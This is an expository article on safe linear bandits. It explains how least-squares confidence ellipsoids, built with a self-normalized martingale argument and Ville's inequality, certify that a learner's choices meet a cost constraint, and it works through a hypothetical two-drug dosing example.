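# Confidence regions for unknown linear parameters in bandit problems, and how they certify safety

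## Choosing strategies when utility and cost are unknown

In a bandit problem, a chooser repeatedly picks among options and finds out how good an option is only by trying it. In a linear bandit problem, each option is a vector of numbers, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. The safe version adds a cost, which is another weighted sum with unknown weights, and a limit that the cost must not exceed while the chooser is still learning. The main tool for both versions is the confidence region, a set of possible weights that the chooser computes from past observations and that contains the true weights with high probability.

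Medicine, power grids and recommendation systems have motivated research on this problem. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of an item that a customer will probably click on but that makes her less likely to return to the site. Clinical trials are a much older motivation, though a largely theoretical one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) quotes a 2015 review which found that nobody had yet used a bandit method in an actual trial, and suggests that a safety guarantee at every stage could help change that.

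### The linear model

In each round $t$ an agent picks a strategy $x_t$ from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of vectors with $d$ entries. The expected utility is the inner product $\langle \theta^*, x_t \rangle$, that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. The expected cost is $\langle c^*, x_t \rangle$, and it must satisfy

$$\langle c^*, x_t \rangle \le \gamma .$$

The agent knows $\mathcal{X}$ and the limit $\gamma$, but not the utility parameter $\theta^*$ or the cost parameter $c^*$, which stay the same from round to round.

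Suppose a doctor treats a long series of similar patients with mixtures of two drugs, A and B, up to one unit of each. A strategy is a pair of doses. Suppose also that a unit of A brings on average 2 points of relief and 1 point of toxicity, and a unit of B brings 5 points of relief and 4 of toxicity, so $\theta^* = (2, 5)$ and $c^* = (1, 4)$. The limit on expected toxicity is $\gamma = 3$. Someone who knew all four coefficients would give a full unit of A and half a unit of B, which brings 4.5 points of expected relief and exactly meets the toxicity limit.

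The doctor knows none of the four. After each patient she reads off two scores,

$$y_t = \langle \theta^*, x_t \rangle + \xi_t, \qquad z_t = \langle c^*, x_t \rangle + \zeta_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ and $\zeta_t$ are noise with mean zero, since patients differ and measurements err. She does not see how the same patient would have fared on another mixture. This is partial feedback, or bandit feedback: information only about the strategy that the agent played.

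Linearity makes such limited feedback useful. A doctor could never try all of the infinitely many mixtures of the two drugs, but every toxicity score is evidence about the same two coefficients, and so about every other mixture. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, motivate the model by noting that methods that treat the options as unrelated lose more as the number of options grows, whereas with a linear structure the loss can depend on the number of coefficients instead.

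### Regret and violation

Two running totals measure how well the agent does. Regret is the utility lost against always playing the best safe strategy $x^*$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle \theta^*, x^* - x_t \rangle, \qquad x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}:\ \langle c^*, x\rangle \le \gamma} \langle \theta^*, x \rangle .$$

The sum uses expected utilities and leaves out the noise, which the agent cannot control (strictly, this quantity is the pseudo-regret). If the doctor gives every patient a full unit of A and a quarter unit of B, each gets 3.25 points of expected relief instead of 4.5. The regret is 125 after 100 patients and keeps growing in proportion to the number of patients. At a minimum, a learning method's regret should grow more slowly than this, so that $R_T / T$ tends to zero.

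Regret means little if one reads it without the cost. Full doses of both drugs would bring 7 points of relief, so in each such round the regret falls by 2.5, at a toxicity of 5. The second total therefore counts the violation,

$$v_t = \max\left(0,\ \langle c^*, x_t \rangle - \gamma\right),$$

which is 2 for the full doses and zero for any safe mixture.

A hard constraint requires that, with high probability, no round break the limit:

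$$\Pr\left(\langle c^*, x_t \rangle \le \gamma \ \text{ for all } t \le T\right) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

A soft constraint allows violations as long as their total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $\sum_{t \le T} v_t = o(T)$. This definition follows *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022), but usage differs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) defines the "soft" violation as the positive part of the summed constraint values, so a round below the limit can offset one above it. If the toxicity limit is 3, one patient at 4 and the next at 2 give a total violation of 0 under that definition, but 1 if the positive part is taken in each round before summing.

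### Why an estimate does not make a strategy safe

If we estimate $c^*$ from the scores and treat any strategy with an estimated cost below $\gamma$ as safe, we may choose an unsafe one, because the estimate can be too low. Suppose the doctor's estimate for drug A is exactly right, but her estimate for drug B is 3 instead of 4. She then believes that a full unit of A leaves room for two thirds of a unit of B, but the true toxicity of that mixture is about 3.67, which is above the limit.

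Picking the best strategy that the estimate permits also leads to violations, because that strategy usually lies right at the estimated limit, where even a slight underestimate of its cost means breaking the true one. More data shrink the error but do not rule out underestimates. If underestimates and overestimates are equally likely, the agent breaks the limit in about half of the rounds, though by smaller and smaller amounts. That may be good enough for a soft constraint, but not for a hard one.

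What the agent needs besides the estimate is a statement of how wrong the estimate can be. A confidence region for the cost parameter is a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ that the agent can compute from the strategies and scores up to round $t$, with

$$\Pr\left(c^* \in \mathcal{C}_t \ \text{ for all } t\right) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The agent can then call a strategy safe only if its cost stays within the limit for every parameter in the region. If the doctor's region for the toxicity of B runs from 1.5 to 4.5, she plans for 4.5 and gives at most 0.44 units of B with a full unit of A. She could safely give 0.5 units if she knew the true parameters. Her patients miss the relief that the extra B would provide, and a smaller region reduces this loss.

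The region shrinks only as the agent collects data, and the agent has to collect them using strategies that are safe. If the doctor is as cautious as possible and gives every patient one unit of A and a quarter unit of B, then after enough patients she knows that mixture's toxicity, 2, almost exactly. But toxicities per unit of $(1, 4)$, $(1.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, 6)$ are all consistent with that total, and the toxicity of the mixture with half a unit of B would be 3, 2.5 and 3.5 respectively. Giving more patients the same mixture won't settle whether the better one is safe. To find out, she has to vary the doses she gives to real patients.

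Methods for ordinary linear bandits vary their choices freely. The usual rule, optimism in the face of uncertainty, is to play the strategy that looks best under the most favourable parameter in the confidence region. Khezeli and Bitar point out that this kind of exploration can break a safety limit, because the rule does not keep the agent from playing strategies that turn out to be harmful.

### A safe place to start

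A hard constraint applies from the first round, when there are no data. The agent therefore needs a safe baseline, a strategy $x_0$ that it knows to be safe before learning starts; Pacchiano and colleagues call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" for their version of the problem. The slack is the gap that the baseline leaves under the limit:

$$\text{slack} = \gamma - \langle c^*, x_0 \rangle .$$

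Slack in the baseline $x_0$ lets the agent experiment safely before it has any data. If the agent knows a bound $S$ on the length of the vector $c^*$, then moving from $x_0$ to $x$ raises the expected cost by at most $S \lVert x - x_0 \rVert$, so every strategy within a distance of slack$/S$ from the baseline is safe whatever the exact coefficients are. The doctor's standard mixture has a slack of 1. With $S = 8$, she can change the dose of B by up to an eighth of a unit without any data, and use the resulting scores to start separating the toxicity of B from that of A. Khezeli and Bitar, who set a floor under the reward instead of a ceiling on a cost, call the corresponding margin an "exploration budget". Their algorithm uses it by mixing the baseline with randomly drawn exploratory strategies.

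Depending on the application, the baseline may be the best treatment to date or the policy that a company already runs. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, assume that the zero vector is a permitted action and that the limit is positive, which makes doing nothing safe. For the doctor, doing nothing has a slack of 3, three times that of the standard mixture, but brings no relief. Utility and slack both affect the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, which depends on how far the baseline's utility falls short of the maximum, divided by the baseline's slack.

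Bernasconi and colleagues proved that, in general, any algorithm that meets a hard constraint has regret proportional to the number of rounds. According to their conference slides, the bad case is a known safe strategy that lies exactly on the limit, which leaves the agent no room to try anything whose cost is uncertain. With a strictly safe baseline, regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and it is lower when the baseline has more slack. Under a soft constraint, regret and total violation can both grow sublinearly with or without slack. The choice between a hard and a soft constraint therefore depends partly on how much slack the baseline has.

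### How much "safe" promises

In this literature, "safe" means only that, under certain assumptions, a stated expected cost stays within a stated limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

A patient might object that the limit applies only to expected toxicity. The mixture with half a unit of B has an expected toxicity of exactly 3, so it counts as safe, but if the noise is symmetric, about half of the patients on it will have a score above 3. *Safety by Design* (2026) sets a stricter limit on the realised cost, which is the cost that actually occurs in the round.

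The probability $1 - \delta$ can refer to a whole run or to a single round. With $\delta = 0.05$ for the run, up to one run in twenty may go wrong, and in such a run the limit may be violated for many patients. Khezeli and Bitar instead state their constraint round by round, with a risk level $\delta_t$ for each round. If these levels add up to at most $\delta$, the constraint holds in all rounds together with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

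Pacchiano and colleagues make typical assumptions. Utility and cost are linear in the strategy. The noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of known scale. The parameters and the strategies have known maximum lengths, expected utilities and costs lie between 0 and 1, and a safe baseline is available. If two drugs together are more toxic than the sum of their separate effects, the linearity assumption fails and the stated probability is no longer guaranteed.

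### Where the model comes from

Statisticians and computer scientists studied forms of the linear problem in the 1990s, and in 2002 Peter Auer gave an algorithm that combined least-squares estimates with confidence bounds. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, analysed a version that allows infinitely many strategies and showed that the best achievable regret grows in general like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis found the exact dependence on dimension when the strategies form the unit sphere in $d \ge 2$ dimensions. In this case, every method has a regret of at least $0.006\, d\sqrt{T}$ for some parameter once $T \ge d^2$, and a method that alternates between exploring and exploiting achieves the same order. For general sets of strategies, they used confidence regions and came within a logarithmic factor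 of that order.

Earlier confidence regions were large and easy to derive incorrectly. When an agent chooses strategies based on earlier scores, each choice depends on past noise. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári list several earlier papers that made mistakes by overlooking this. Their 2011 construction holds for all rounds at once and gives much smaller regions. In a two-dimensional experiment, it reduced regret by about an order of magnitude compared with the algorithm of Dani, Hayes and Kakade. Khezeli and Bitar use it for their safety guarantees, as do Amani and colleagues.

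Safety constraints first appeared in conservative bandits, which were studied for a finite set of options in 2016 and for the linear model in 2017. The agent's cumulative reward must stay above a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have earned, so gains in good rounds can offset losses in risky ones. In 2019 Amani and colleagues imposed a linear limit on each round separately, which medical treatment and power grids seem to need. Khezeli and Bitar also constrained each round, requiring the expected reward to stay above a minimum. Pacchiano and colleagues gave the cost its own parameter, and their regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$. In that model, safety increases the regret by a factor that depends on the baseline but does not worsen its growth rate.

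The approach has changed little since. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents chooses only actions that are safe for every parameter in a confidence region. The regret proof in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) starts from the event that the estimate is within a set distance of the true parameter at every stage.

What does vary is the feedback, on which both the validity and the size of the region depend. The doctor's two scores are a fairly generous case among these:

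- The agent sees only its utility and has to work out the cost through a known relation between the two.
- It gets separate noisy measurements of utility and cost, as the doctor does.
- In a repeated game it sees the opponent's moves and estimates from them the strategy behind them.
- After a whole tree of decisions and chance events it sees only the final outcome.
- It gets a bare yes or no, for instance whether a patient had a side effect.
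- It sees the cost that occurs in the round, and the limit applies to that cost and not to its average.
- It measures how a robot performs under given settings, where the cost is not a linear function of the settings.

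## What feedback must satisfy to give a confidence region

The standard confidence region comes from least squares. The agent fits a linear cost to the scores it has seen so far, and the region consists of all parameters within a certain distance of the fitted one. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) show how large that distance must be if the feedback meets five conditions. We use the doctor's toxicity scores as the example, but her relief scores give a region for the utility parameter in the same way.

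### Five conditions on the feedback

The score must be linear in the unknown parameter, $z_t = \langle c^*, x_t \rangle + \zeta_t$, and the agent must know the vector $x_t$ before the noise $\zeta_t$ occurs. The score need not be linear in the doses, so the doctor can add an entry to $x_t$ for the product of two doses if she suspects the drugs interact. The timing matters because patients who feel ill may stop taking a drug. If the doctor records the doses they took, $x_t$ depends on the same bad reaction that raises the score, and the fit cannot separate the effect of the doses from that reaction. Recording the prescribed doses avoids this, but she then learns how toxic it is to prescribe a dose, which may differ from how toxic it is to take it.

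The noise must have mean zero given everything that happened before, including the choice of $x_t$. Overestimates and underestimates then tend to cancel, no matter how the agent picks its strategies. This condition is weaker than independence because the noise may be larger at high doses, or after a run of bad reactions, as long as its mean stays at zero.

Its tails must be sub-Gaussian with a known scale $R$. Formally, for every number $a$,

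$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{a \zeta_t} \mid \text{past}, x_t\right] \le e^{a^2 R^2 / 2} .$$

Normal noise with variance at most $R^2$ qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays within an interval of length $2R$. If toxicity scores run from 0 to 10, then $R = 5$ is large enough, whatever their distribution.

The agent also needs the bound $S$ on the length of $c^*$, which is its only information about $c^*$ in directions it has not measured.

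Finally, the parameter must stay the same so that the agent can pool old scores with new ones. In their conference slides, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe the parameter as weights that are "unknown but fixed".

None of the five conditions restricts how the agent chooses its strategies. The agent may follow a fixed plan, react to every score, or let an adversary choose.

### The region and its radius

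The agent estimates $c^*$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda \lVert c \rVert^2$ on long vectors:

$$\hat c_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s=1}^{t} z_s x_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s x_s^\top .$$

$V_t$ is the design matrix. It grows in the directions that the agent measures, and the penalty $\lambda > 0$ keeps it invertible even before the first measurement. The region is the ellipsoid

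$$\mathcal{C}_t = \left\{ c : \lVert c - \hat c_t \rVert_{V_t} \le \beta_t \right\}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_{V} = \sqrt{v^\top V v} ,$$

with radius

$$\beta_t = R \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2} \det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S .$$

Measuring distance in the norm given by $V_t$ makes the ellipsoid narrow where the agent has many measurements and wide where it has few.

The radius has two terms because the estimate has two sources of error. Substituting the model for the scores gives

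$$\hat c_t - c^* = V_t^{-1} N_t - \lambda V_t^{-1} c^*, \qquad N_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \zeta_s x_s .$$

The vector $N_t$ collects the noise of all rounds. The other term arises because the penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero. This term has length at most $\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$ in the norm given by $V_t$, since no eigenvalue of $V_t$ is smaller than $\lambda$.

To put numbers in, let the doctor count toxicity in units of eight points, so that her bound of 8 on the length of $c^*$ becomes $S = 1$. Let the noise have scale $R = 0.25$, which is two points, and take $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$. She has given 99 patients a full unit of A alone and 96 patients half a unit of B alone. The squared doses add up to 99 for A and 24 for B, and no patient has had both drugs, so $V_t$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 25. Its determinant is 2,500, with square root 50, and

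$$\beta_t = 0.25 \sqrt{2 \ln (50 / 0.05)} + 1 \approx 0.93 + 1 = 1.93 .$$

The region extends $1.93/\sqrt{100} \approx 0.19$ to each side of the estimate for A and $1.93/\sqrt{25} \approx 0.39$ for B, or 1.5 and 3.1 in the original points. The true toxicity of B is 4 points per unit, so after 195 patients the doctor still knows rather little about it.

More than half of this radius comes from $\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$. A smaller penalty $\lambda$ reduces that term but increases the logarithm. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces the radius to about 1.39, but the radius would rise again if $\lambda$ became very small. The doctor must choose $\lambda$ before the trial, because the proof requires a penalty that does not depend on the data.

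The radius grows slowly as data accumulate. With four times as many patients on each drug, it rises from 1.93 to 2.02, while the margins for A and B fall by roughly half, to 0.10 and 0.20. Each new measurement multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by $1 + \lVert x_t \rVert^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. The first patient on A doubles the determinant, and the ninety-ninth increases it by about one percent. If all strategies have bounded length, the radius grows at most like $\sqrt{d \log t}$.

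### Why the guarantee covers every round

Choosing doses based on earlier scores can bias ordinary estimates, even in a tiny trial. Suppose the doctor gives one patient half a unit of B alone. The expected score is 2 points, and the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the patient scores 3, she gives up on B. If he scores 1, she treats one more patient with the same dose. Her average score is then 3 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 2.25 instead of 2. The average is biased even though the noise has mean zero for every patient, because she takes a second measurement only after a chance underestimate, so a chance overestimate is never corrected.

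The textbook confidence ellipsoid for regression assumes that the doses do not depend on the scores. If the noise is also normal, then $N_t$ is normal, and a quantile of the chi-square distribution gives the exact size of the ellipsoid. This reasoning fails when doses depend on earlier scores. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, cite results that least-squares errors can then be larger than usual and need not be normal even in the limit of infinite data. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) notes that the chi-square ellipsoid may also miss its stated probability in finite samples when the noise is not normal.

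A textbook region's coverage guarantee also applies to only a single round. If the doctor recomputes a 95 percent interval after every patient, the interval will almost surely miss the truth eventually if the trial runs long enough. This is because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the error repeatedly exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard deviation.

The proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues deals with both problems by following the accumulated noise from round to round. It begins with a fixed vector $u$ and the process

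$$M_t(u) = \exp\left( \frac{\langle u, N_t \rangle}{R} - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \langle u, x_s \rangle^2 \right), \qquad M_0(u) = 1 .$$

One can think of $M_t(u)$ as the wealth of a gambler who bets in every round that the noise will push the estimate in the direction $u$. Round $t$ multiplies the wealth by $\exp(\langle u, x_t \rangle \zeta_t / R - \langle u, x_t \rangle^2 / 2)$. Once $x_t$ is known, the number $\langle u, x_t \rangle$ is a constant, and the sub-Gaussian condition with $a = \langle u, x_t \rangle / R$ implies that this factor has expectation at most 1. The gambler therefore cannot expect to gain in any round, whatever happened before, which means that $M_t(u)$ is a supermartingale.

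The gambler does best if $u$ points in the direction in which the noise actually accumulates, but nobody knows that direction in advance. So the proof spreads the initial stake over all directions, by averaging $M_t(u)$ over a normal distribution for $u$ with mean zero and covariance $(\lambda I)^{-1}$. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, and in this case the integral has a closed form:

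$$\bar M_t = \left( \frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det(V_t)} \right)^{1/2} \exp\left( \frac{\lVert N_t \rVert^2_{V_t^{-1}}}{2R^2} \right) .$$

The determinants measure how much spreading the stake loosens the bound. Robbins and Siegmund used the same kind of averaging in 1970 to study when Brownian motion crosses a boundary. The normal distribution used in the averaging is only a proof device and doesn't represent a belief about $c^*$.

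Ville's inequality finishes the argument. It states that a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. The expected wealth at that point is still at most 1, so the event cannot have a probability above $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, then, $\bar M_t < 1/\delta$ in all rounds, and taking logarithms gives

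$$\lVert N_t \rVert^2_{V_t^{-1}} \le 2R^2 \ln \frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2} \det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta} \quad \text{for all } t .$$

The square root of the right-hand side is the noise term of the radius. The argument holds whatever the agent's reason for choosing $x_t$, provided the choice is settled before $\zeta_t$ occurs. The doctor's habit of dropping B after a bad score biases her estimate, but the radius is large enough to allow for it.

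Because the guarantee holds for all rounds at once, the doctor can keep the tightest limits from any round without increasing $\delta$. Suppose she gives 300 further patients A alone. The determinant grows, and her margin for B widens slightly, from 0.386 to 0.395, although she has learned nothing new about B. She can still use the earlier, tighter limits for B, because with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true parameter lies in every region she has computed, and therefore in their intersection.

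For two coefficients and normal noise of standard deviation $R$, the textbook 95 percent confidence ellipse has a squared noise term of $2R^2 \ln(1/\delta) \approx 5.99 R^2$. The adaptive region, which gives the stronger guarantee, adds $R^2 \ln(\det V_t / \det \lambda I)$. In the doctor's example, this brings the total to $13.82 R^2$ and increases the noise part of the radius from 0.61 to 0.93. That seems a modest increase for a region that remains valid when the doctor chooses every dose using all earlier scores and looks at the result after every patient.

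Fixed plans do not always give smaller regions. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a separate noise bound for data collected before learning starts. For noise of scale 1, the bound is $\sqrt{8 d \ln 6 + 8 \ln(1/\delta)}$. It does not grow with the amount of data or require normal noise, but its constants are large. In the doctor's example it would give 1.81, nearly twice the adaptive figure.

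### Valid but too large to be useful

A confidence region can be valid but too large to be useful. The set of all parameters of length at most $S$ is valid with certainty from the first round, but it never shrinks. Dani, Hayes and Kakade used an older region. By the formula that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote, its radius in the doctor's trial would be about 34 after 195 patients instead of 1.93, giving margins of 3.4 for A and 6.8 for B. The doctor already knows that neither coefficient exceeds 1, so she would learn nothing from this region.

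Even with the newer radius, a region stays large in directions that the agent never measures. Suppose the doctor had given all 195 patients her standard mixture of one unit of A and a quarter unit of B. The design matrix would then have an eigenvalue of about 208 in the direction of that mixture and an eigenvalue of $\lambda = 1$ at right angles to it. The radius would be 1.84, a little smaller than in the trial with separate drugs. But in the unmeasured direction, the region would extend 1.84 to each side of the estimate, which is wider than the known bound of 1. With more patients on the same mixture, that eigenvalue would stay at 1 while the radius grew slowly. The radius therefore indicates little about how useful a region is unless it is read together with the design matrix.

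Bayesian intervals can fail in the opposite way, by being narrow and missing the true function. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2023) compared them with regions whose proof also averages over a distribution. The Bayesian intervals were slightly narrower when the prior was good, but no longer contained the true function when it was bad. The other regions only became wider with a bad prior.

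How much validity matters depends on what the agent uses the region for. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study the optimistic rule for ordinary linear bandits with the radius replaced by an arbitrary constant $\alpha > 0$, which may be far too small for a valid region. They prove that the regret still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the set of strategies has a smoothly curved boundary, as a ball does. On such a boundary, the best strategy shifts with every small change in the estimate, so the agent measures all directions as a side effect. In their experiments on the unit ball, the regret followed this rate even though the regions excluded the true parameter in most rounds.

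This positive result helps little where safety is at stake. On a polygon, the best strategy under the estimate is typically a corner, and it stays at that corner when the estimate changes slightly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a case where regret then grows linearly in $T$ with constant probability for every sufficiently small $\alpha$. A binding linear limit on cost cuts a flat face into any set of strategies, so the set of safe strategies lacks the curvature that the positive result needs. Even low regret would not be enough, because a guarantee of safety requires the true parameter to lie in the region.

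### When a condition fails

**Heavy tails.** If large errors are too common, the expectation of $e^{a\zeta_t}$ is infinite and the gambler's wealth is no longer a supermartingale. A milder version of this problem is easier to overlook. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a severe reaction that adds 500 points of toxicity. This raises the expected toxicity by half a point, but there is about an 82 percent chance that none of the doctor's 195 patients has the reaction, in which case she cannot detect it from her scores. The noise is bounded and therefore still sub-Gaussian, but its $R$ is well over 100 points, not the 2 points she would guess from the scatter of her data.

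Some methods need much less than sub-Gaussian tails. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, require only a known bound on some absolute central moment of order greater than two, such as the average cubed size of the noise. Their result concerns repeated measurements of one mean, such as a series of patients on the same mixture. For linear bandits, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives a region that holds in all rounds with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$ under heavy-tailed noise and corrupted scores. It weights each observation by the inverse square of its own scale, so less reliable scores move the estimate less. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* keeps the ridge estimate and supplies other bounds for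 the accumulated noise, to which the agent adds a term for the penalty. All of these methods need some assumption about the tails, because without one no finite number of scores could rule out a rare and enormous loss.

If patients understate their symptoms, the noise does not have mean zero, and more data shrink the region around the wrong parameter. If every score is half a point too low and the proportions of patients on A and B are the same as before, the true coefficients fall outside the doctor's region after roughly 1,100 patients, even without any random noise.

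A constant bias is easy to correct. The doctor adds an entry that always equals 1 to each vector of doses, and the bias becomes one more coefficient to estimate. She can separate it from the others if she varies the doses enough. If the bias changes from patient to patient, she needs a bound on it. When the absolute values of the biases add up to at most $C$ over the whole trial, adding $C$ to the radius is enough, and the region still shrinks as the data accumulate. But if every score may be off by $b$, the radius has to grow by as much as $b\sqrt{t}$. The width of the region in a well-measured direction is roughly the radius divided by $\sqrt{t}$, so it cannot fall below a limit that depends on $b$, however many patients she treats.

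**A drifting parameter.** When bacteria become resistant or a hospital's patients grow older, $c^*$ changes, and old scores are biased evidence about the present. A common repair is to use only the last $w$ rounds. Suppose that the parameter moves by at most $\rho$ per round and that the agent measures one direction in every round with a vector of length 1. The margin in that direction is then about

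$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{w}} + \rho\, w ,$$

where the first term covers the noise and the penalty, and the second covers the drift within the window. With $\beta = 2$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the best window is 100 rounds long and leaves a margin of 0.3. A longer window would include too much outdated evidence and a shorter one too much noise, so in this case the uncertainty never disappears. The agent also has to know $\rho$, and it must divide $\delta$ among the different windows if it wants a guarantee for the whole run.

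Setting the noise scale $R$ too high keeps the region valid but makes it wider than necessary. In the worked example, doubling $R$ to 0.5 increases the radius from 1.93 to 2.86. Setting $R$ too low invalidates the proof. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the doses follow a fixed plan, and the doctor sets $R$ to 0.25. The accumulated noise then exceeds its supposed bound at the end of the 195 patients with a probability of about 17 percent, although her stated error for the entire trial was 5 percent. If a method adjusts the region's width to the observed scatter, overestimating the noise widens the region less, but the method still needs a valid upper limit on the noise.

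If the norm bound $S$ is too small, the formula understates how far the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. In the worked example $S = 1$, but the noise term widens the region to a ball of radius 1.61 before any data arrive, so it contains every parameter up to that length. Once there are data, the effect of an understated $S$ depends on which directions the agent measures. Overstating $S$ is safe, but each extra unit adds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the radius, so a smaller $\lambda$ reduces the increase. Doubling $S$ to 2 adds 1 to the doctor's radius when $\lambda = 1$ and only 0.32 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Researchers have tested the effect of a wrong bound on robots, where the cost function is not linear in the settings.

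Suppose the two drugs interact, so that the true toxicity in points is $A + 4B + 2AB$, which is not linear in the doses. The doctor who gave each patient only one of the drugs has no evidence of the interaction. Her data fit the linear model well, but it predicts a toxicity of 3 for a full unit of A with half a unit of B, when the truth is 4. She can fix this by adding the product of the doses to each vector, which makes the response linear in three coefficients. The region for the new coefficient then remains wide until she treats some patients with both drugs, because patients who received only one drug provide no information about it.

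This repair requires the agent to know which terms could matter. Flynn and colleagues allow any known function that maps the strategy to a vector, and note that their general bound also covers nonlinear functions outside a finite list of terms. If the expected score is a known function of $\langle c^*, x \rangle$, as in common models of counts and yes-or-no answers, a region built from the likelihood is the natural choice. If the form of the response is unknown, its deviation from linearity acts like a bias, and the agent again needs a bound on the size of that deviation.

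### Smaller regions since 2011

Later work has mostly kept the structure of this proof, which combines a supermartingale, an average and Ville's inequality, and has looked for a better process to use in it. Flynn and colleagues average over predictions of the scores themselves, and they let the agent refine the distribution over predictions during the run, as long as it does so before the next score arrives. This bounds the distance between the list of true expected scores and the list of observed scores. Their region contains every parameter of length at most $S$ whose expected scores satisfy this bound.

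For one choice of the distribution, their analytic bound has the same centre and shape as the 2011 ellipsoid, but the squares of the two terms add up instead of the terms themselves:

$$\beta_t' = \sqrt{\, 2R^2 \ln \frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2} \det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta} + \lambda S^2 \,} .$$

The doctor's radius falls from $0.93 + 1 = 1.93$ to $\sqrt{0.93^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.37$, a reduction of 29 percent, which halves the area of her ellipse. This is close to the largest percentage reduction the formula can give, which occurs when the two terms are equal. In a long trial the logarithm dominates and the percentage reduction shrinks.

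Flynn and colleagues also tested how much smaller regions help an agent. They had several bandit methods tune a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on three data sets for 500 rounds, and repeated each run 100 times. Average accuracy over the rounds was higher with their tightest region than with the 2011 region on all three data sets (0.818 against 0.764, 0.744 against 0.722, and 0.954 against 0.929). The best accuracy found during a run was almost the same, for example 0.893 against 0.891, so the smaller region mainly helped the agent avoid poor settings. Avoiding poor choices is a modest benefit in tuning, but it might be the larger part of the gain when the agent is choosing treatments for patients.

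Adapting to the noise that actually occurs can also narrow confidence intervals. In the standard proof, each round reduces the gambler's wealth by an amount that depends on $R$, even if the noise turns out to be small. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada instead use the observed squared deviations, plus a cubic correction that still depends on $R$. The bets shrink as data accumulate, so the correction soon matters much less than the squared deviations. After 1,000 observations, their intervals were about 0.77 times as wide as the usual ones when the true standard deviation was half the assumed scale, and 0.63 times as wide when it was a quarter. They were slightly wider than the usual ones when the assumed scale was exactly right. The improvement was larger for intervals valid in all rounds, which were between 0.48 and 0.53 times as wide as those of a standard method after 10,000 observations with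 a true standard deviation of half the assumed scale. These figures are for a single mean, so they don't carry over directly to an ellipsoid for several coefficients. But Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada expect bandit methods to benefit, and the benefit seems greatest for an agent that has to guess $R$ cautiously.

Likelihood-ratio regions start from a different measure of fit. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, include every parameter whose negative log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}_t$ is close enough to the minimum:

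$$\mathcal{C}_t = \left\{ c : \mathcal{L}_t(c) - \mathcal{L}_t(\hat c_t) \le \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d \ln \max\left(e,\ \frac{2 e S L_t}{d}\right) \right\} .$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the most likely parameter of length at most $S$, and $L_t$ limits how steeply $\mathcal{L}_t$ can change. The proof uses the likelihood of the data under some other parameter divided by their likelihood under the true one. This ratio's expected next value equals its current value, so Ville's inequality applies. One formula covers normal, yes-or-no and count data. For normal noise, the resulting region is of the same order as the one by Flynn and colleagues. For yes-or-no data, earlier bounds contained a term $S \ln(1/\delta)$. Lee and colleagues remove the factor $S$ from this term, so $S$ enters only through a logarithm.

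Likelihoods also make it easy to combine different kinds of feedback, because the log-likelihoods of separate observations add. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses this to build a single region from ratings of individual options and comparisons between pairs. A comparison measures the difference between two vectors, which can be twice as long as either vector, so its contribution to $L_t$ has an extra factor of 2.

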